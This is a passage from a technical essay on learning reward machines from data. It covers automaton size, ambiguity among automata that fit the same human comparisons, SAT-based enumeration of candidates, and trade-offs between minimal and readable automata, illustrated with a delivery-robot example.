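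*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) defines its machines so that they read one symbol at a time, as the delivery robot's automaton did at first. This keeps the labels short if events occur one at a time, but if several can occur at once, each combination needs its own symbol and the number of edges goes back up. Papers also differ in what they count as one edge. *FORM* encodes "checkpoint 4 or checkpoint 5" as two edges between the same pair of machine states, where a drawing might show a single arrow with "or" in its label.

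Some notations reduce the number of machine states as well as edges. *FORM* does this with first-order logic, which can refer to all objects of a kind or to any one of them, as in "visit all yellow checkpoints". The delivery robot's automaton would then have only four machine states (collecting, ready, done and failed) and four edges, however many items there were. The condition on the edge from collecting to ready would be that the robot has picked up every item.

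*FORM* still has to track which items the robot has. It keeps a buffer of everything the robot has observed since the machine entered its current state, and checks the condition against that record. The buffer can still hold any of the 1,024 combinations, though the drawing no longer shows them.

Levina and colleagues' numeric reward machines achieve a similar reduction by reporting whether the number of uncollected boxes has just fallen, has reached zero, or neither. The machine has only two states before the task is complete, however many boxes there are. But the agent can't learn directly from it because different stages of the task share a state. Software has to convert it back into an ordinary reward machine, which again grows exponentially.

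This is a good trade for an inspector if the software works correctly. The inspector wants to check the rule "every item", which is much easier to check as a phrase than as 1,024 machine states. But the description is this short only if the automaton treats all items alike. A learned automaton that ignores decorations in one combination out of 1,024 needs a longer description, because the notation would have to spell out the exception.

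### Machine states that come from the learner and its data

The numbers so far are for automata as small as the task allows, but learned automata can be much larger. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' 2023 paper compares several learners on MilkBucket, a task in which an agent must make a bucket and then fetch milk. This takes three events in a fixed order. Two learners that look for minimal automata each produced one with four states and three edges. DeepSynth, which also learns automata from recorded runs, produced 13.4 states and 93.2 edges on average.

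DeepSynth does this because it has a different aim. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues explain that it looks for an automaton that predicts well which event can come next. In their grid world, the agent can come across almost anything at almost any time, so there is little to predict, and the automaton overfits by recording accidents of the runs it was learned from. Overfitting makes the automaton harder to read because it adds states and gives each one about seven edges instead of fewer than one, so the three steps of the task are hard to find among the unrelated edges.

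Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues, who developed DeepSynth, report smaller differences in *Symbolic Task Inference in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They tested it on 23 benchmarks and compared each automaton with the smallest one that would describe the task. The sizes matched in 17 cases. In the other six, which included the video game Montezuma's Revenge, DeepSynth's automaton was larger. For three simple crafting tasks, it had six states when three would have been enough. The agent didn't know the task in advance, so DeepSynth treated everything the agent had observed on the way to the reward as potentially necessary.

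Hasanbeig and colleagues also tried MINT, a tool that starts with a large automaton and merges machine states that seem equivalent. One crafting task has only two steps, grass and then a smith's table. DeepSynth learned an automaton with six machine states for it, while the smallest well-fitting automaton from MINT had 49. With other settings, MINT merged too much, in extreme cases leaving only one machine state. A reader could not have inferred that the task had two steps from the number of machine states alone.

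The amount of data also matters. In *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025) studied an agent that can't see everything relevant to its situation. In one example, a door opens only if the agent has picked up a key, but its observations don't show whether it has the key. Wu and colleagues therefore learn two automata: a transition machine, which tracks the hidden facts that determine where the agent can go, and a reward machine, which tracks those that determine reward. Before learning the reward machine, they add the transition machine's current state to every observation.

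An experiment on a 25 × 25 grid tested how much this step helps by leaving it out. The table shows how many states the learned reward machine had.

| | 1,000 traces | 10,000 traces |
|---|---|---|
| With the transition machine's state | 2 | 2 |
| Without it | 218 | 15 |

The transition machine had seven states. A single reward machine that did both jobs would need at most 7 × 2 = 14 states, one for each pair. With 10,000 traces, the learner found 15 states, which is close to what the task requires if one machine has to track everything. With 1,000 traces, it found 218 states, at least 204 of which are unnecessary.

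Less data led to a larger machine, probably because the learner merged some states wrongly. Like Rahmani and Fu's algorithm, it merges machine states unless the data show them to be different, so when data are scarce it can merge states that should have stayed separate. These mistakes probably cause contradictions later that it can resolve only by keeping other states apart. An inspector who received the 218-state machine might conclude that the task was very complicated, when the main problem was a shortage of traces.

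Noisy rewards also inflate an automaton if it has to reproduce every reward exactly. JIRP, the learner from *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, has this requirement. Corazza and colleagues tried it on their mining example after letting the price of the ore vary by up to 0.2 in either direction. The robot is paid when it reaches the market, and each machine state has only one output for that event. If 100 deliveries bring 100 different prices, the machine needs at least 100 states, although five are enough for the task. If the same trace ever earns two different prices, no machine can reproduce both.

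JIRP ran out of time in this experiment as it tried ever larger machines. Corazza and colleagues' own learner avoids the problem by accepting any reward within a known distance of the expected one. Inconsistent human judgments could similarly enlarge a machine learned from comparisons, since the learner may need extra states to fit each mistaken preference. Detector errors can also add states.

### How large the published automata are

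The table lists the sizes of some learned automata from published work. It leaves out the oversized machines that authors present as failures.

| Source | What the automata describe | Machine states |
|---|---|---|
| Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, 2021 | Crafting and WaterWorld tasks | 3 to 8 |
| Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, 2023 | MilkBucket | 4 |
| Hsiung and colleagues, 2023 | Text patterns | 3 to 14 |
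| Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024 | Games and navigation | 2 to 12 |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | A 25 × 25 grid | 2, plus 7 in the transition machine |

Hasanbeig and colleagues describe their automata as human-interpretable. The largest they draw, for a task with two keys, has 12 machine states. Wu and colleagues, who report the most recent figures, say their method makes reward machines more compact and interpretable. The larger of their two automata has seven states, and the reward machine itself has two. Every automaton in the table is smaller than the one for delivering four items in any order.

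The cost of learning is one reason why these automata are small. In Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' 2021 experiments, automata with three machine states took 0.2 or 0.3 seconds to learn, one with six took about a minute, and those with seven took between 36 and 50 minutes. The one with eight took 103 minutes on average, and the learner ran out of time on it in nine runs. *FORM* explains the steep rise by counting the candidate rules that this kind of learner has to choose from. With $|U|$ machine states, $|\mathcal{P}|$ propositions and at most one edge from one machine state to another, there are

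$$(|U|-2)(|U|-1) \cdot 2|\mathcal{P}|$$

candidates. For the delivery robot, that means 160 with two items, 3,264 with four and about 25 million with ten, and the learner has to find a combination of them that fits every trace.

Newer methods learn automata faster. Wu and colleagues' method took 56 seconds on a five-phase task on which two earlier methods ran out of time. It merges the states of a starting automaton, and its running time grows only polynomially with that automaton's size. This makes larger automata faster to learn, but it doesn't make the ten-item automaton smaller.

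## Checking whether the data single out one automaton

A person can read a six-state automaton in a few minutes, but the drawing doesn't show whether other automata would fit the same data. Automata that fit equally well can differ in the names of their machine states, which is always harmless. They can also differ in their reward values, in how they spread reward over a run, or on traces the environment can't produce, and these differences are harmless only under certain conditions. Differences on traces that nobody compared can be serious, and there can be a great many of them.

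### How one gap leaves 216 automata

Suppose people have compared many runs of the two-item delivery robot, but the robot never stepped on a decoration while it was holding an item. Suppose also that the comparisons settle everything else. Three of the 24 entries in the automaton's table are then free: the next machine state after d in `coffee`, in `mail` and in `both`. Each of them can be any of the six machine states, so

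$$6^3 = 216$$

automata fit the data, and only one of them is the intended one.

Any two of the 216 automata assign different values to at least one trace. They all have six machine states, so a search for a minimal automaton does not favor any of them. In 91 of them, at least one arrow for d leads to `done`, which gives the robot its full reward for stepping on a decoration. In others, a decoration counts as a missing item or makes the robot start again. The recorded runs visited every machine state, so checking that the data covered every state would not have revealed the gap.

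One comparison can settle each free entry. For `coffee`, a person compares c d c m o with c m o. After c d, the first trace goes through the whole job, c m o, which ends in `done` from every machine state except `failed`. If the person prefers c m o, then d must lead from `coffee` to `failed`, and 36 automata remain. The traces m d c m o and c m d c m o settle `mail` and `both` in the same way.

Repeating the whole job in these traces matters. The shorter trace c m d o would also be worth 0 if d led from `both` back to `none`, `coffee` or `mail`, because the robot would reach the office with something missing. Comparing it with c m o would therefore leave four of the six possibilities open.

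With ten items, the robot can be holding any of 1,023 non-empty combinations, and each has its own arrow for d. About $10^{3080}$ automata would fit the data, and singling out the intended one takes 1,023 comparisons. At ten seconds each, that is just under three hours. It would probably take longer, since the traces are up to 22 events long.

### Differences that can be harmless

Renaming the states matters only to the software that lists the candidates. Such software usually relies on a SAT solver, a program that searches for yes-or-no values satisfying a set of constraints. *Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification* (2016) reports that a simple search finds each automaton with $n$ states $n!$ times, once for every way of numbering the states. Its method removes the copies by adding constraints that fix the order of the numbers. The robot's automaton has 120 numberings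 even if the starting state comes first, so without such constraints the 216 candidates would appear as 25,920.

The same paper also filters out automata that differ only in arrows that no training example uses. This shortens the list, but it removes automata that an inspector needs to see, because the 216 differ only in those arrows.

Reward values are a second source of ambiguity. Hsiung and colleagues call two automata order-respecting equivalent if they put every pair of traces in the same order. An automaton that outputs 5 and 6 orders the robot's traces exactly as one that outputs 0 and 1 does, so comparing traces cannot distinguish the two. REMAP therefore needs the teacher to supply the exact value of each counterexample.

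Changing the outputs from 0 and 1 to 5 and 6 can be harmful. If the robot receives the output at every step and the run ends on delivery, it earns 5 for each step it delays, so it could learn never to deliver. With three outputs, the size of the gaps between them matters too. Suppose a delivery after breaking a decoration earns some value between 0 and 1. A careful route avoids the decorations but reaches the office in time on only 80 per cent of runs, while a direct route always gets there in time but always breaks a decoration. The careful route is better if that value is 0.5 and worse if it is 0.9, even though both values put all the traces in the same order.

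Reward can also move from one part of a run to another. In potential shaping, a designer assigns a number $\Phi(u)$ to each machine state $u$ and adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(u') - \Phi(u)$$

to the reward whenever the machine goes from $u$ to $u'$. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The additions cancel out over a whole run, so the best behaviour stays the same.

Let $\Phi$ be the number of items the robot is holding, with 0 for `done` and `failed`, and ignore discounting. In the version of the automaton with rewards on its arrows, each pickup now earns 1 and the delivery earns 1 − 2 = −1, so the total for a completed delivery is still 1. The penalty for delivering would alarm an inspector, but the automaton is right as long as every run continues to `done` or `failed`. If a time limit can cut runs short, the alarm is justified, because a robot that collects both items and then waits ends up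 with 2.

In the mail room example, the robot could reach the room only by passing the coffee machine, so the environment couldn't produce some traces. Automata that differ only on such traces are equally correct. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* assumes a unique machine to keep the explanation simple, though its algorithm also works without that assumption. If a run ends as soon as the robot steps on a decoration, nothing can follow c d, so the automaton only has to output 0 at that point. Of the 216 automata, 125 then get every possible run right, and the other 91 reward a broken decoration.

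However, 124 of those 125 are harmless only while that rule holds. If engineers later let the robot continue after an accident, each of the 124 will reward some run it shouldn't. An inspector therefore has to know where the automaton will be used as well as where the data came from.

### What unlimited comparisons would still leave open

Collecting more data removes some kinds of ambiguity but not others. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what would remain unknown after infinitely many comparisons. They assume that people judge runs by total discounted reward. People may compare full runs, which start where the environment starts, or fragments, which can start and stop anywhere. Their answers may be free of errors, or wrong more often when two totals are close.

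| What people compare | What stays unknown |
|---|---|
| Fragments, with mistakes | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Full runs, with mistakes | Potential shaping, and rewards for unreachable steps |
| Fragments, without mistakes | At least the scale of the rewards, and rewards for impossible steps |
| Full runs, without mistakes | At least potential shaping, scale, and rewards for unreachable steps |

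Fragments are more informative than full runs because they expose shaping. In the shaped automaton above, picking up the coffee earns a reward of 1 immediately, so a person who compares that fragment with an empty one can tell the shaped automaton from the original.

More surprisingly, people who make mistakes reveal more than people who don't. The model of mistakes that Skalse and colleagues use gives the probability of choosing the better of two runs as

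$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the totals and $\beta$ measures how reliable the person is. With $\beta = 4$, people would prefer an undamaged delivery to a damaged one 88 per cent of the time if the difference were 0.5, and 60 per cent of the time if it were 0.1. The frequency of mistakes therefore reveals the size of the gap, which error-free answers never do.

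This advantage is fragile. Skalse and colleagues point out that it requires many repetitions of the same comparison and mistakes that follow the formula exactly. REMAP treats every answer as certain, so it can't use this advantage.

Error-free answers can fail to determine even the best behaviour. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves this with two examples in which different rewards lead to the same comparisons but different best actions. One example depends on chance, as with the careful and direct routes, and the other on people comparing segments of a fixed length.

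The robot can illustrate the problem with segments. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1, the office is eleven steps away, and stepping on a decoration ends the run with a penalty of 10.5. People who see only ten-step segments prefer walking, with a total penalty of 10, to breaking a decoration. But the whole walk has a penalty of 11, so the robot does best by breaking a decoration at once. If the penalty for breaking one were 11.5 instead, walking to the office would be best, but every comparison of ten-step segments would come out the same.

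Skalse and colleagues' theorems are about ordinary Markovian rewards. They also apply to a reward automaton whose machine states and arrows are known, because its reward is Markovian once the machine state is included in the environment state. When the arrows are unknown, as with the 216 automata, ambiguity about them adds to the ambiguities in the table.

### Listing every automaton that fits

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) shows how software can list all the candidate automata. The method learns from an optimal expert's behaviour rather than from comparisons, but several of its ideas also apply to comparisons.

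They first decide which differences between reward machines to ignore. An observer can see the environment state and the propositions so far, but not the machine state that guides the expert. The most the observer can learn is the prefix tree policy, which gives the probability of each action for each environment state and each sequence of propositions that can lead there. Two reward machines are policy-equivalent in an environment if their optimal policies produce the same prefix tree policy. This definition ignores differences due to renaming, potential shaping and traces that the environment can't produce. It applies to one environment at a time, so two policy-equivalent machines may lead to different behaviour in another environment.

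The definition requires each machine to have a single optimal policy. Shehab and colleagues ensure this by giving the expert a small bonus for varying its actions, which also makes it try every action occasionally.

The method then looks for negative examples, pairs of proposition sequences that must lead to different machine states. Suppose the delivery robot is in a corridor. After the sequence c it usually heads for the mail room, but after c m it usually heads for the office. The position is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the machine state, and c and c m form a negative example.

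A SAT solver turns these examples into a machine. It uses one variable for each combination of machine state, proposition and next state, to record whether that transition exists. The two-item robot would need 6 × 4 × 6 = 144 variables. The constraints require exactly one next state for each machine state and proposition, and different final states for each negative example. The search starts with one machine state and adds more until the solver finds a solution. A separate step then finds rewards that make the expert's behaviour optimal.

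Shehab and colleagues can add an optional constraint called non-stuttering, under which a proposition that has just led to a machine state changes nothing if it is seen again. The delivery robot satisfies this, since picking up coffee twice is the same as picking it up once. The constraint would leave 48 of the 216 automata, including the one that ignores decorations whenever the robot is holding something. The constraint would be wrong for a robot that had to fetch three cups of coffee.

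The software lists all the solutions by forbidding each one it finds and running the solver again. In the patrol task, an agent on a 4 × 4 grid has to visit areas A, B, C and D in order. The solver found six machines, all of them the true machine with its states renumbered. The true machine has four states and its starting state is fixed, so the other three can be numbered in 3! = 6 ways. In a block-stacking task with three target arrangements, the solver found two machines, which were also renumberings of the true one, but a variant with a forbidden configuration left more than 1,000 candidates.

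Such a list could be misleading if the observations were too short, because a longer sequence might rule out some of the candidates. Shehab and colleagues prove that sequences of length

$$|S|\,u_{\max}^2$$

are always enough, where $|S|$ is the number of environment states and $u_{\max}$ is the largest number of machine states allowed. To see why, imagine running the true machine and a learned machine side by side in the environment. There are at most $|S| \times u_{\max} \times u_{\max}$ combinations of environment state and two machine states. A longer sequence must visit some combination twice, and cutting out the loop between the two visits leaves a shorter sequence that ends in the same combination. Any contradiction that a long sequence could reveal therefore also appears in a short one.

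For the patrol task, the formula gives a sequence length of 256, but sequences of length 6 were enough. With corridors between the rooms, the agent crossed more squares to reach each area, and Shehab and colleagues used sequences of length 9. The guarantee would be hard to use on large automata, since for the ten-item robot on a 16-square grid the formula gives a length of almost 17 million steps. The published version, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, extends the theory to a finite set of demonstrations and includes tests on a robotic arm and on data from mice.

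The solver can use comparisons in much the same way. If a person prefers c m o to c d m o, and the preference depends only on the output at the end, the two traces must end in different machine states, just as in a negative example. A tie is less informative, since two different machine states can have the same output. Shah and colleagues' SAT method takes pairwise preferences directly, along with traces that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable.

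The amount of data is very different, though. The patrol task produced 7,264 negative examples even after non-stuttering had removed most of the duplicates. An observer with access to the expert's policy gets these without extra effort, whereas a person would need about 20 hours to answer as many comparisons at ten seconds each.

### Finding the comparison that separates two candidates

Because comparisons take a lot of work, it helps to choose ones that separate the remaining candidates. Software can find a separating trace by running two automata in step. It starts both in their starting states, follows every event, and stops when it reaches a pair of states with different outputs. For example, one candidate might match the intended automaton except that it ignores decorations once the robot has both items. After c m d, the intended automaton is in `failed` and the other is in `both`. After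 o, they output 0 and 1, so the trace c m d o separates them. The search can't take long, because two six-state automata have only 36 pairs of states.

Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, use a search of this kind to determine whether a given way of collecting data could ever distinguish two models of an environment whose behaviour depends on history. In one example, the agent can wait, which produces a random signal of left or right, or run. Running repeats the first signal in one model and produces another random signal in the other. An agent that always waits reaches both memory states in the first model, but its data fit the two models equally well. Murjani and Patel prove that the odds between such models never change, however much data the agent collects.

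Their algorithm searches the pairs of states that the data collection can reach. If the two models never differ there on an action that the agent might take, more data of the same kind won't help tell them apart. Otherwise, the algorithm returns the missing experiment, which in this case is to run after seeing a signal. Its results matched a brute-force check on all 3,700 pairs of models in their tests.

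Murjani and Patel study observed outcomes, but the warning also applies to comparisons. If two automata give the same value to every trace that a data-collecting policy can produce, all comparisons between those traces will fit both. The search is also fast enough for large automata. The algorithm took 4.65 seconds to check 1,001,000 pairs of states, and two automata for the ten-item robot have about 1,053,000 pairs. But it compares two models that someone has already proposed. Murjani and Patel leave open how to decide whether the data single out one model from a whole class.

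### Choosing questions when many candidates remain

When there are many candidates, a learner can look for questions that rule out a large share of them whatever the answer. Comparing c d m o with c m o leaves 108 of the 216 automata either way, because the first trace is worth 1 if d leads from `coffee` to `coffee`, `both` or `done`, and 0 if it leads to `none`, `mail` or `failed`.

A question with two possible answers can at best guarantee to halve the list, so reducing 216 automata to one takes at least eight such questions in the worst case. The three comparisons described earlier can be enough because they test a good guess, that decorations are always forbidden. If the guess is wrong about `coffee`, the person calls c d c m o and c m o equal, and 180 automata remain. For ten items, halving would take about 10,233 questions, compared with 1,023 for testing the guess. A person could settle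 all these questions by stating once that decorations are never allowed, but a learner whose queries cover only traces cannot elicit such a rule.

Shehab and colleagues tested a halving strategy in their 2026 paper on raw state trajectories. The learner's task is harder there because it isn't given the labelling function and must also infer which grid squares count as A, B, C or D. It samples the remaining candidates and searches for two trajectories that lead to the same machine state in half of the sample and to different ones in the other half. It then checks whether the expert acts differently after the two trajectories. If so, it can discard the half that predicted the same machine state. If the expert acts the same way, the learner can't discard any candidates, because different machine states can lead to the same actions.

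On the patrol task, trajectories of length 6 left 1,152 candidates. The learner then checked up to 250 pairs at each greater length. With a sample of 200 candidates, 96.6 per cent of 30 trials had narrowed the candidates to the 36 renamings of the true solution by length 13. Randomly chosen pairs still left 378 candidates on average. If each distinct machine appeared 36 times among the 1,152, there were only 32 distinct machines, and five checks would have been enough if each had halved the remaining candidates. The learner was allowed up to 1,750 checks, which is reasonable with a recorded policy but too many for most people.

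In a warehouse task with a danger zone, the same strategy recovered the true machine in all 15 trials when it sampled 100 candidates at a time, while choosing pairs at random made almost no progress. Shehab and colleagues describe the method as a foundation rather than a practical tool, because it assumes access to the expert's exact policy in a small, discrete environment.

A comparison gives more information than a check of the expert's actions if the person judges by final output alone, because a tie then also rules out candidates. But under Shah and colleagues' assumption that nobody prefers an unacceptable trace to an acceptable one, preferring c m o to c d c m o no longer shows that breaking a decoration is forbidden, because both deliveries might be acceptable and one just better than the other.

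Under this assumption, unless the person calls the traces incomparable, a comparison is certain to separate two automata only if each accepts a trace that the other rejects. No comparison between the intended automaton and any of its 215 rivals meets this condition, because the rivals all accept every trace that the intended automaton accepts. A tie between c d c m o and a known failure such as d would settle the matter, but a person might reasonably prefer the run that at least delivered something. A membership query about c d c m o avoids this problem. Shah and colleagues' learner usually chooses its questions by taking two remaining candidates, finding up to four traces that distinguish them, and picking the question that leaves the fewest candidates in the worst case.

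### A procedure for the inspector

Together, these methods give an inspector a way to check a learned automaton before reading it:

1. Give a solver all the comparisons and ask for a second automaton that fits them and isn't a renaming of the first.
2. Run the two automata in step to find a trace on which they differ. If the environment can't produce such a trace, note the difference, forbid that rival and go back to step 1.
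3. Ask a person to compare the trace with one whose value is already known.
4. Add the answer to the data, discard whichever automaton it contradicts, and repeat until the solver finds no more rivals.

The inspector never needs the full list of candidates, which would be impossible to produce for the ten-item robot. However, the number of comparisons depends heavily on which trace the software picks in step 2. If it always picks the shortest separating trace, it might present c d, c d o, c d m o, c d c o and c d c m o in turn, each time ruling out one more destination for a single arrow. Checking the two-item robot could then take 15 comparisons, whereas c d c m o and its two counterparts would rule out the same destinations in three.

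The solver also needs a limit on the number of machine states, and its result holds only within that limit. Hsiung and colleagues prove that any other automaton that fits REMAP's answers either has more machine states or differs only in its output values. In the second round of the one-item example, REMAP had therefore found the only three-state automaton that fitted, and it was wrong. If the inspector had allowed a fourth machine state, the solver could have produced the correct automaton as a rival, and the search would have led to the trace d c o. A person would then have needed only to compare d c o with c o, rather than find the mistake in the drawing.

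## Choosing between the smallest automaton and the most readable one

When several automata fit the data, most learners return one with as few machine states as possible. That is a sensible default, but the smallest automaton may have no failure state, or may not distinguish success from failure. Other selection rules aim more directly at readability. They also differ in how they fill gaps in the data, and some of those ways are dangerous.

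### The case for the smallest automaton

An automaton with fewer machine states takes less time to read. Lutz, Wittbold and colleagues look for minimal automata for this reason and appeal to Occam's razor (*Interpretable Anomaly Detection via Discrete Optimization*, 2023).

A small automaton is also less likely to overfit. A tree-shaped automaton with a separate state for every distinct trace prefix can fit any consistent data, but it only memorizes the traces. Lutz and colleagues learned automata with two to ten states to detect unusual action sequences in seven household tasks. Two states worked well for six of the tasks, and no size worked well for the seventh. For four tasks, some larger automata did markedly worse, which suggests overfitting.

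Corazza and colleagues note that agents also learn faster with a minimal machine. One common algorithm learns a separate policy for each machine state, so each unnecessary state adds another policy to learn.

The last advantage is a standard form. If the value of every possible trace is known, there is exactly one minimal Moore machine, apart from the names of its states. Software can compute it quickly from any correct automaton by merging states that give the same outputs for every continuation. Two inspectors starting from different but equivalent automata will therefore get the same drawing.

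Many minimal automata may fit a finite set of traces, as the 216 candidates showed, and finding even one is hard. In 1978, E. Mark Gold proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any automaton with at most a given number of states fits a finite data set. His problem concerned Mealy machines, according to *minimum inferred finite state automaton* (2016), so it is close to the problem of learning reward machines. Rahmani and Fu's result for comparisons, described earlier, is similar.

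Settling for an automaton that is merely close to the smallest doesn't remove the difficulty. Pitt and Warmuth (1993), in *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated Within any Polynomial*, proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an automaton with fewer than

$$\mathrm{opt}^k$$

states, where opt is the smallest possible number and $k$ is any constant. With $k = 2$, a guarantee of this kind would still permit 35 states where six are enough, and the theorem rules out even that as a general promise. It also holds if the algorithm may return a regular expression or a grammar instead. Solvers often do find the smallest automaton in practice, as earlier sections showed, but only for small ones.

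When the data contain mistakes, the smallest automaton that fits them perfectly may still be large. Shvo, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Sequence Classification via Discrete Optimization*, tested a learner that put accuracy on the training data first and the number of states second. Their own learner, DISC, accepts some errors in exchange for a simpler automaton, and its automata were orders of magnitude smaller. In a game where players solve a science mystery, DISC correctly identified the player's goal in 78 per cent of new traces, against 46 per cent for the other learner. On one set of malware traces, DISC did worse, with 60 per cent against 73 per cent.

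### When the data never require a failure state

Suppose that none of the compared runs of the two-item delivery robot touched a decoration. In the earlier example with 216 candidates, the robot had at least stepped on one before picking anything up, and those runs required the state `failed`. Now nothing requires it. The smallest consistent automaton has only five machine states: `none`, `coffee`, `mail`, `both` and `done`. Each has an arrow for d that can lead to any of the five, so

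$$5^5 = 3{,}125$$

automata tie for smallest.

All 3,125 automata are wrong because they give the robot its full reward for d c m o. Whichever state d leads to, the events c m o lead from there to `done`. The intended automaton has six states, so a search that stops at the smallest size never reaches it. If a person compared d c m o with c m o and preferred the second, that one comparison would rule out all 3,125.

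Allowing a sixth state makes the intended automaton a candidate again, along with many others. Even if only d can lead to the new state, there are about 12 million ways to fill in the table. Requiring the smallest automaton at least keeps the number of candidates down.

An inspector might notice that a failure state is missing, but there may be nothing in the drawing to remind them of it. If every arrow for d is a self-loop and the drawing omits self-loops, the letter d doesn't appear at all. The notation can help, as when Parac and colleagues define a reward machine so that it always has a rejecting state. An inspector would then see `failed` with no arrows leading to it. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' definition allows the set of rejecting states to be empty, so the drawing could leave `failed` out.

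### When success and failure become one state

In the form with rewards on the arrows, minimization merges `done` and `failed` into a single state called `end`, so the intended automaton also has five machine states. A search for the smallest automaton therefore includes it, even if no run touched a decoration. But in that case, each of the five arrows for d can lead to any of the five states and give a reward of 0 or 1, so the intended automaton is one of $10^5$ automata tied for smallest.

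The merged automaton gives the right rewards, but only the number on the arrow (1 for o, 0 for d) distinguishes a delivery from an accident. In Corazza and colleagues' machine for the mining robot, bringing ore to market and falling into a trap also lead to the same terminal state.

Merging can also cause mistakes later. Suppose an engineer extends the task so that the robot earns a second reward for returning to its charger after the delivery. If the engineer adds an arrow from `end`, a robot that has broken a decoration can also earn the second reward.

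Some definitions of a reward machine make this merger impossible. In the definitions used by Parac and colleagues and by Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, the reward for a step depends only on the machine states before and after it. Every step from `both` to `end` would then give the same reward, so o and d must lead to different states. This adds one machine state, but the reader no longer has to infer failure from a reward of zero.

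Shehab and colleagues found a related problem in a machine learned from an expert's behaviour. In their task, a robot must stack three coloured blocks into arrangement a and then arrangement b without passing through a forbidden arrangement, d. The true machine has four states. Once the robot succeeds, it receives a reward of 1 at every step. If it passes through d, it receives 0.2 immediately and nothing afterwards.

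The learner sees the expert's actions but not the rewards. Once the robot has succeeded, every action earns the same reward, so the expert acts at random. After a failure, no action earns anything, so the expert also acts at random. The learner therefore can't tell from the expert's later actions whether a run from a to b passed through d on the way.

The solver found more than 1,000 machines that fit the expert's behaviour when given observed sequences of up to eight steps and a limit of four states. With a limit of three, it found only one, apart from renamings of its states. The expert behaves identically only in the success and failure states, so the smaller machine must merge those two.

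The three-state machine may still train an agent correctly. Shehab and colleagues discount future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, so a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10. The machine can give a reward of that size on the arrow for b and a much smaller one on the arrow for d. But an inspector would see the goal and the forbidden arrangement lead to the same state, and would have to tell them apart by the size of their rewards.

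Watching the expert for longer wouldn't help to tell success from failure, because the expert always behaves the same way after both. Asking a person to compare runs would help, as long as they judge only how each run ended.

### When the reward does not depend on a necessary step

In an example from Wu and colleagues, the smallest machine predicts every reward correctly but leaves out half of the task. An agent moves between a corridor and three rooms. It must pick up a key in the orange room, use it to enter the locked cyan room, reach the toilet there, and then sit on a sofa in the lime-green room. It earns a reward of 1 for sitting down after reaching the toilet. If it sits down too early, the episode ends without a reward.

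The minimal reward machine has two states, one before the agent reaches the toilet and one after. It predicts every reward correctly, because the agent can't reach the toilet without the key. But the agent perceives only the area it is in. In the corridor, neither its observation nor the machine state shows whether it has the key, so it can't tell whether to go to the orange room or the cyan one.

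Whether this is a flaw depends on what the inspector wants to know. The key affects where the agent can go but not its reward, so the two-state machine describes the reward most clearly. Adding states for the key would help the agent, but a reader might then mistake the key for part of the goal. Wu and colleagues' transition machine, described earlier, keeps track of the key, so the reward machine can stay small.

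The omission becomes an error if the designers care how the agent gets in. Suppose a later version of the agent is strong enough to force the door. The two-state machine gives it the same reward for entering that way, and the original data could not have revealed the problem because the lock had always enforced the rule.

Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, in *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, had already argued in 2019 that the smallest machine can be of little use to an agent with limited vision. In their example, pressing a button makes a cookie appear at random in either a red or a blue room. The agent earns 1 for eating the cookie and can see only the room it is in. They compare three machines that all define this reward:

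- A machine with one state pays 1 for each cookie and remembers nothing.
- A machine with three states amounts to a plan: press the button, try the blue room, then try the red room.
- A machine with four states records what the agent can know, which is that there is no cookie, that it is in one of the two rooms, that it is in the red room, or that it is in the blue room.

The three-state machine is enough for the best possible behaviour, but to find it a learner would have to work out the best policy for every candidate. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore look for machines that predict what can happen next. For each step $t$ in the data, let $u_t$ be the machine state and $\sigma_t$ the set of true propositions. Let $N(u_t,\sigma_t)$ contain every set of propositions that ever came next in the same situation. The learner minimizes

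$$\sum_t \log |N(u_t,\sigma_t)|.$$

A step with only one possible successor adds nothing to the sum. The one-state machine scores badly because the agent may or may not find a cookie in the red room. The four-state machine scores better because once the agent has found the blue room empty, a cookie must be in the red room. Adding machine states can never worsen the best achievable score, so the learner also needs a limit on the number of states.

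Under this criterion, the learner chooses the states and arrows without using the rewards, then fills in the rewards as averages from the data. The criterion is therefore a poor fit for the delivery robot. In a building where any event can follow any other, a one-state machine predicts the next event as well as the six-state one, so tracking the coffee or the mail would not improve the predictions. It would if the propositions included "delivery completed", as the cookie example includes "ate a cookie". Even then, the learner would merge `done` and `failed`, because no delivery can follow either.

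### Fewer states, more edges or longer labels

Automata with the same number of states can differ in how much there is to read. The 3,125 five-state automata each have between five and ten edges, counting all arrows from one state to another as a single edge.

Shorter edge labels can also require more states. Suppose the robot may bring either coffee or tea (t) to the office. The smallest automaton has four machine states, and the edge from `none` to `holding` carries the formula "c or t". A learner can cap the number of alternatives, or disjuncts, on an edge. With a cap of one, the automaton needs separate states for holding coffee and holding tea. It then has five states and seven edges instead of four of each, but each edge has a single letter.

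For two drinks, most readers would probably prefer the formula. When a formula combines several alternatives and negations, the extra states may be worth it. A cap can also hide the fact that the two drinks are interchangeable. The formula makes this obvious, but in the larger automaton the reader has to compare two states to see it.

### How readability rules fill a gap in the data

Lutz and colleagues go further than a cap and add penalties meant to make the drawing less cluttered. The user decides how heavily each one counts:

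- One penalty favours self-loops, which drawings usually omit.
- Another favours parallel arrows, so that different events lead to the same next state.
- The third favours arrows into a sink state, a state with output 0 that the automaton can never leave.

Lutz and colleagues show four automata produced from the same data using different penalties. The automata aren't equivalent, and the researchers leave the choice to the user because "there is no clear best model".

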